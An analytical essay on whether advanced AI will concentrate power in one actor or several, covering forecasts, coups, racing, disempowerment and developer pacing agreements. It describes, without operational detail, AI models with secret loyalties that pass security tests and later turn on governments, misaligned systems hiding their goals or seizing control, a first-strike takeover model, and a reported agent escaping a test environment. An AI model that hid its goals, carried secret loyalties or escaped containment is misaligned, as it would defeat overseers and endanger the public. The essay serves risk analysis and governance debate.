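The calculation does not allow for attempts that fail harmlessly because a rival catches up or a government steps in, which are the possibilities B and C cover. If half of the attempts that avoided catastrophe failed in this way, the unipolar figure would fall to 8% and the multipolar figure would rise to 33%.

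Other differences between forecasts come from definitions. The essay's 17% leaves out some outcomes in which someone, or an AI, gains a decisive advantage. The essay classifies the outcome as multipolar if a country gains the advantage and then gives it up, and as a catastrophe if an AI takes over. A single superintelligence under joint international control is multipolar in the essay but unipolar in *The Polarity Problem*, which counts superintelligent systems. So two people who expect the same events by 2035 could still report different probabilities.

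The same is true of the claim that AI is "normal technology", which Narayanan makes with Sayash Kapoor (no relation to Akash Kapur). They expect the effects to spread through the economy gradually, as those of electricity did, but not to be small. Narayanan and Kapur think AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035, but that the more important question is whether AI will change human life more than any earlier technology. That is mostly a disagreement about which question to ask. The factual disagreement is about whether AI can take over research and speed up its own development. If it does, "normal" will be the wrong description.

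### Does AI have a reference class?

Convergence Analysis, a research group, argues that many questions about catastrophic risk from AI have no clear reference class. For example, there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate how often humanity survives. The group adds that forecasters have done poorly on AI. In a 2019 tournament about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus, the predictions only narrowly beat chance. The results were more favorable in an analysis of a different set of AI questions on the site, but it also found that AI questions tend to be harder than others.

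This is a serious objection to any confident estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage, including the 10% above. It applies much less to market shares. Companies still sell AI models to customers who compare prices, and rivals still copy those models, so past markets are relevant even if none is a perfect match. When a reference class is doubtful, it makes sense to try several. For a single developer, starting from 33% instead of 22% raised the final estimate from 15% to 23%, a real difference but one that would reverse few decisions.

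Breaking an event into steps also makes past evidence more useful. There is no record of decisive advantages, but there are records of how long rivals take to copy a technology and how quickly governments respond to a threat. But long chains of steps almost automatically produce small probabilities. Multiplying five steps of 50% each gives 3%, which is too low if the steps tend to happen together.

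Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. Planners describe several plausible futures and look for policies that work in most of them. Gahntz does this with two uncertainties, but the method becomes unwieldy as their number grows. Convergence Analysis describes one study with 14 uncertainties that could combine into more than 15 million scenarios. The study's researchers surveyed experts to reduce these to four, so the choice of scenarios still depended on experts' forecasts.

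### What should change the forecast

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| One developer earns over 60% of model revenue for two years running | Single developer much more likely |
| A developer raises prices sharply and keeps its business customers | Single developer more likely |
| Another company reaches the frontier, as Meta did in 2026 | Single developer less likely |
| Open-weight models stay within six months of the frontier through 2028 | Decisive advantage less likely |
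| One developer's lead, measured in months, grows for two years | Single developer and decisive advantage more likely |
| The US government takes over a leading developer | Decisive advantage more likely |
| The United States and China agree to inspect each other's largest data centres | Decisive advantage less likely |

In Brandt and Segal's survey of experts, more than 60% said that nationalising a leading developer would concentrate frontier capabilities, and more than 65% said that a major open-source release would spread them. The effect of a binding treaty is harder to interpret. In the survey, 43% expected one to concentrate capabilities, perhaps because arms control agreements limited the number of nuclear states. A treaty could therefore leave fewer countries at the frontier while making it harder for any of them to dominate the rest.

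Revenue growth is a useful sign of whether the historical record still applies to AI. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would take about six years to match the size of today's world economy. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that either growth has to slow or AI has to transform the economy. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and a year of growth at that quarterly rate would more than quadruple it. If growth is still that fast in 2029, comparisons with telephones and personal computers should count for much less.

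Grogan expects the most important AI work of the next decade to happen in classified programmes that don't appear in public rankings or revenue figures. If so, the first signs of a large lead might be indirect, such as a government buying unusually large numbers of chips or leading researchers no longer publishing.

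## Risks with one leading actor and with several

Even a probability of about 10% that one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage matters, because the others might never get a second chance. A world with several strong actors is more likely, but most of its risks are different, and a measure that reduces the danger in one world can increase it in the other.

### Coups with obedient AI

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs help from many people, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson made this point in an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and officials who doubt that an order is legal tend to delay it. AI that obeyed every instruction would remove this protection, because one person could command a huge workforce that would never refuse.

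*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and planning, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

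Only exclusive access depends on one developer having a lead. AI with personal or secret loyalties could also be a danger in a country with many competing developers, if its government bought most of its AI from one of them. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army bought equal numbers of robots from three companies, a secret loyalty in one company's model would give the plotter control of a third of the robots instead of all of them.

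AI could also make coups harder. A developer can train a model to refuse illegal orders, and every copy would then tend to refuse, whereas a large army is likely to contain some soldiers who would obey. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, so outsiders need to be able to inspect the model. Davidson told Gultasli that progress would be hardest to observe if it came from better software. A company needs no new data centres for that, and perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people would control the result.

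The plotters would be taking a risk themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power and would have few humans left to control it. If the AI was misaligned, meaning its goals differed from those its makers intended, the coup could end with the AI in power.

### A leader that nobody can check

A sole leader's AI could do great harm even if nobody planned to misuse it. If it was misaligned and hid the fact, no other developer would have a system strong enough to expose or resist it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the chance of a world shaped by one superintelligence being safe is roughly the chance that the system is aligned.

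The best argument for a single leader is that it has time to be careful. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. A six-week delay uses up about a fifth of the lead over a rival seven months behind, the recent average for Chinese developers, and all of the lead over a rival six weeks behind.

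Even a leader with time may fail to reach a safe arrangement. In 1946, during its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan, under which it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and after the first Soviet test the US sped up work on the hydrogen bomb. A sole leader in AI could also offer terms, but its rivals would have a similar reason to distrust them.

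### Values that nobody can change

Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides, the economy fell too far behind or a foreign power invaded. Advanced AI would make each of these less likely to end a dictatorship. AI systems don't age, so their copies could enforce one ruler's values indefinitely, even after the ruler died. An army of obedient machines wouldn't change sides. If the ruler also dominated the whole world, there would be no foreign power to invade and no richer country to fall behind.

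Good intentions wouldn't remove the danger. Britain supported the slave trade in 1750 and didn't abolish it until 1807. If its government had been able to fix the law permanently in 1750, the trade might never have ended, and governments today probably have moral blind spots too.

A dominant actor could, however, use its power only to stop others from building catastrophic weapons or uncontrollable AI, and leave everything else to individual countries and their voters. But this requires an actor that could rule the world and chooses not to, and nobody could stop a later leader from reversing that choice. In *Introducing AI Futures*, OpenAI prefers a balance in which no actor or small group of actors can dominate the rest. OpenAI is one of the companies that could become dominant, so its statement is useful only if others can hold the company to it.

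### Attacking before it is too late

The period in which one actor pulls ahead may be more dangerous than what follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries dispute something worth 100 to each. The weaker one has a 40% chance of winning a war today, and a war would cost it 20.

Value of fighting today: 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20

If the weaker country waits, the stronger country's AI will let the stronger country decide how much the weaker one gets. The weaker country will prefer to fight today if it expects to get less than 20. The stronger country might sincerely offer 40, which would be better for both sides, but nothing would hold it to the offer once it was dominant. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon used it in 1995 to explain why rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off.

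Nuclear weapons reduce the weaker country's temptation to attack by making war more destructive. If its losses from the war were 60 instead of 20, fighting would be worth −20, and it would be better off waiting. Sabotaging the leader's data centres is more tempting than war because it might seem much less harmful to the attacker, but the leader could retaliate.

The leader has a reason to strike first as well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for power-seeking AI systems. In their simplest version, the first system defeats the second if:

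attack time < lag + defence time

In one of their examples, with times read in days, the second system is 60 days behind the first, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The first system wins because its attack is finished long before the second system's defence is ready, after 63 days. In another, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. The second system's defence is then ready after 18 days, before the attack is finished, so the result is multipolar. The time a system takes to become powerful doesn't affect the result, because both systems need the same amount.

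Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that attackers have the advantage in hacking when both sides invest little, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. With much more investment, a defender might find nearly all the flaws. Having more AI projects also tends to shorten the lag, which helps the defender. The simple model assumes that any attack made in time succeeds completely, which is a strong assumption if the target country has nuclear-armed submarines.

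### Why several developers race

Competition makes it harder for anyone to take over, but it also leaves each developer with less time for testing. Suppose two equal developers are competing for a prize worth 100. Each can test its new model thoroughly or skip the testing. The risk of a disaster that destroys the prize is 2% if the winning model was tested and 10% if it wasn't. If only one developer tests, it finishes too late and gets nothing. The table shows what one developer can expect to earn.

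| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 49 | 0 |
| Developer skips tests | 90 | 45 |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them. Each then has an expected payoff of 45, although each would have 49 if both tested. A developer with no rival would test, because its expected payoff would be 98 with testing and 90 without.

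The pressure to skip tests depends on how much of the market the winner takes. If skipping them brought a developer only 52% of the market, its expected payoff would be 0.9 × 52, or 46.8, which is less than the 49 it would expect if both developers tested. In this example, skipping the tests against a careful rival is worthwhile only if it wins more than about 54% of the market. Two developers that distrusted each other might still both skip the tests, since one that tested alone would expect about 43, compared with 45 if both skipped them. But a company that expects several firms to share the market has less reason to rush than one that expects the winner to take everything. The belief that AI is winner-take-all could therefore cause harm even if it is wrong.

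*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Amodei says Anthropic tries to start a race to the top instead, by showing that a careful company can succeed so that others copy its methods. As one piece of evidence, he reports that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

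Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays at the frontier to set an example also makes its rivals race, and that it could set the same example from second place. The first objection is hard to answer, because Anthropic's growth gives OpenAI and Google an obvious reason to hurry. Anthropic might have less influence from second place if other companies copy it because of its success, but Amodei's account of recruitment doesn't show that Anthropic had to be first.

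### More people with dangerous tools

When several developers offer similar models, more people can get hold of dangerous capabilities. If each of n actors has a small chance e of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 0.1% chance of doing enormous damage, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5% with five actors and 63% with a thousand. Even very trustworthy actors are therefore dangerous in large numbers if any one of them can do that much damage.

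AI that finds software flaws already creates this problem. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort to fix flaws that frontier AI systems found in some of the internet's core infrastructure. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, expects other dual-use capabilities to follow, each with a race to use it for good before malicious people use it for harm. Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by six or seven months, so defenders with access to the best models have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability.

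A single developer wouldn't necessarily be safer than several, because it could sell the same capability to millions of customers. The number of people with access matters more than the number of companies that provide it. But a single developer could add a safeguard for all its customers at once, whereas users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Wide access also helps people defend themselves, and OpenAI thinks the right balance of power requires it. Whether wide access helps more than it harms probably depends on the field, because a company can repair software in days but a new vaccine takes much longer.

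### Conflict between actors with AI

In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, by the end of the century human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of these happened. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences so that each could still retaliate against a first strike.

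This is some evidence that a world with several powers can be stable, but it comes from one contest in which the main weapons changed slowly. States had decades to get used to hydrogen bombs, and AI might produce new weapons much faster. Davidson told Gultasli that technology and political crises might both move about ten times faster than in the past. A government decision that takes a day would then be as slow as one that takes ten days now, a serious problem for democracies that have to consult parliaments and allies. He would rather use AI to speed up negotiation than hand more power to one leader. Two governments could each explain their aims to an AI system, which would search thousands of possible agreements and propose one within a day, with people still making the final decision.

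Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar world unless it leads to lasting conflict. If AI systems fought one another for years, humanity could die out as a civilian casualty, even if many of the systems were aligned.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition could also leave people powerless without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could fill all of these roles more cheaply, firms and governments would have much less reason to consider people's interests.

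Competition drives companies to hand decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would be slower and more expensive than one that let AI decide, so it would lose customers. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI seemed likely to take, which would speed up the change. Companies could then spend some of their profits from AI to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to stop.

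People might lose influence while appearing to do well. Suppose national income is 100 and workers earn 60 of it. If income grew tenfold while the workers' share fell to 6%, they would still earn 60, but the other 940 would go to whoever owned the AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI companies bid up the prices of land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

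People could vote to tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that lives on taxes from AI has little incentive to represent its citizens. Oil states are a rough comparison. Several that live mainly on oil money have never been democratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive a change in who pays for the state. The example is only partly reassuring, though, because Norway still relies on its citizens for nearly all of its work.

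*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now, since progress hasn't paused. A bigger uncertainty is whether AI can take over nearly all human work, because people would keep much of their bargaining power if a few essential jobs still needed them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event, so regulators may never have a clear moment to step in. A single dominant actor could resist competitive pressure because it would have no competitors. But it would also have little need for its citizens, so they would depend entirely on its goodwill.

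### One good system or one bad one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future shaped by one superintelligent AI with a future shaped by many, using a thought experiment in which each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system shapes the future, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems do, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people might still have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do. They tentatively conclude that several systems are safer than one.

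With only five systems, and if each one's chance is independent of the others', the numbers are:

At least one aligned: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

At least one misaligned: 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%

The figure that applies depends on what a single system can do. If one aligned system can protect everyone, five systems give a 41% chance of safety, about four times the chance with one system. But five systems give almost no chance of safety if one misaligned system can destroy everyone. The table also includes a case in which the majority of the systems decides the outcome.

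| Chance that each system is aligned | Safety with one system | Safety with five, if one aligned system can protect | Safety with five, if the majority decides | Safety with five, if one misaligned system can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99% | 59% |

Someone who doesn't know whether protection or destruction is easier can calculate a break-even point between the two extremes. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, five systems are safer than one if the chance that one aligned system can protect everyone is above 24%. If each has a 90% chance of being aligned, that threshold rises to 76%. The case for having one system therefore gets stronger as alignment methods become more reliable, because another system mostly adds a chance of a good one when alignment is rare and of a bad one when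 it is common.

Which case applies depends partly on the technology. A misaligned system that could release an engineered disease might need to succeed only once, while an aligned system would have to prevent every attempt. In computer security, an aligned system that found and repaired flaws first might protect nearly everyone.

Real developers are also not independent. They read the same research, train on much of the same text, hire one another's staff and sometimes distil one another's models. A flaw in a common method could therefore affect all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five systems turn out the same way, either all aligned or all misaligned, and a 50% chance that they are independent. The chance of at least one aligned system is then:

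0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 41% = 25%

If all five systems always turned out the same way, the chance that at least one is aligned would be 10%, the same as with a single system. Five companies that use the same methods are therefore a weaker safeguard than you would expect from the market-share figures. Shared methods help in the opposite case, where one misaligned system can destroy everyone, because they raise the chance that all five are aligned from almost nothing to about 5%. The calculation ignores the possibility that misaligned systems cooperate with one another.

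### Agreements among a few developers

A field with a few large developers is a middle case, and it reasonably describes the frontier in 2026. The developers can check one another and are few enough to agree on limits. An agreement among three companies requires trust within three pairs, while an agreement among twenty requires trust within 190.

The economics of cartels shows another advantage of small numbers. Suppose n firms keep to an agreement and each receives 1/n of a total profit of π every year. A firm that cheats takes all of π for one year, after which the agreement collapses and it earns nothing. If a firm values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, it does better by keeping to the agreement when:

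(π / n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms will cooperate if δ is at least 0.5, but twenty need a δ of at least 0.95. This assumes that the other firms would notice if one cheated and could still punish it. A developer that expected cheating to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have no punishment to fear, so the agreement could fail even between two firms.

Leaders of the largest developers began to support limits in the autumn of 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). Amodei called for slower progress a few days later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed the idea. OpenAI had already written in *Our principles* that it expected to work with governments and other developers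 on serious safety problems before going further.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The concern is fair, because a limit on everyone can preserve the leader's position, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law. A safety agreement and a cartel need the same conditions to work, so outsiders would need to check whether an agreement was serving safety or protecting the companies from competition.

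### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also defended competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". They were therefore trying to keep several developers while removing some of the pressure to race.

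They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p each time, then:

loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

For example, if a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a perplexity that no developer could go below without the required safeguards.

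Perplexity is an attractive limit because every developer already measures it. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores back to GPT-3.5, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan said he was eager to collaborate but gave three reasons why perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. It misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. For instance, a developer could stop just short of the limit and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning, making the model much more capable while its score stayed within the limit.

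The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for now, since nobody can break a limit that has no number. But OpenAI does tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, and it says it paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment.

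Amodei published a more specific plan on the same day. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. According to Parekh, the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. Its shares rose about 8% that day, so investors don't seem to have expected the wait to cost much. The difference suggests that a company will do much less alone than it would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

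### Checking without helping rivals

An agreement to slow down needs a way to detect cheating, and competition makes that harder. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, because the details would be useful to a competitor. But without the evidence, the public and any rival asked to slow down in return have to rely on METR's word.

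Outside evaluators who can see everything and publish only their conclusions may be the best compromise. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic also published figures on the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If other developers reported the same measures and let in the same evaluators, each could have some confidence in the others without seeing their secrets.

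An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. If the American companies stopped at a limit, Chinese developers would reach it about seven months later at their recent pace, or somewhat later if they depend on distilling American models. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and could extend it with tighter chip controls. A longer lead would allow more time for precautions, but it would also give China more reason to fear being overtaken, which increases the danger of sabotage. Davidson suggested to Gultasli that China might accept a joint agreement, because it isn't in the strongest position and could gain a larger role in governing AI. He didn't think the time had come to pause, but he wanted the terms ready before a crisis, since negotiating them could take too long once one began.
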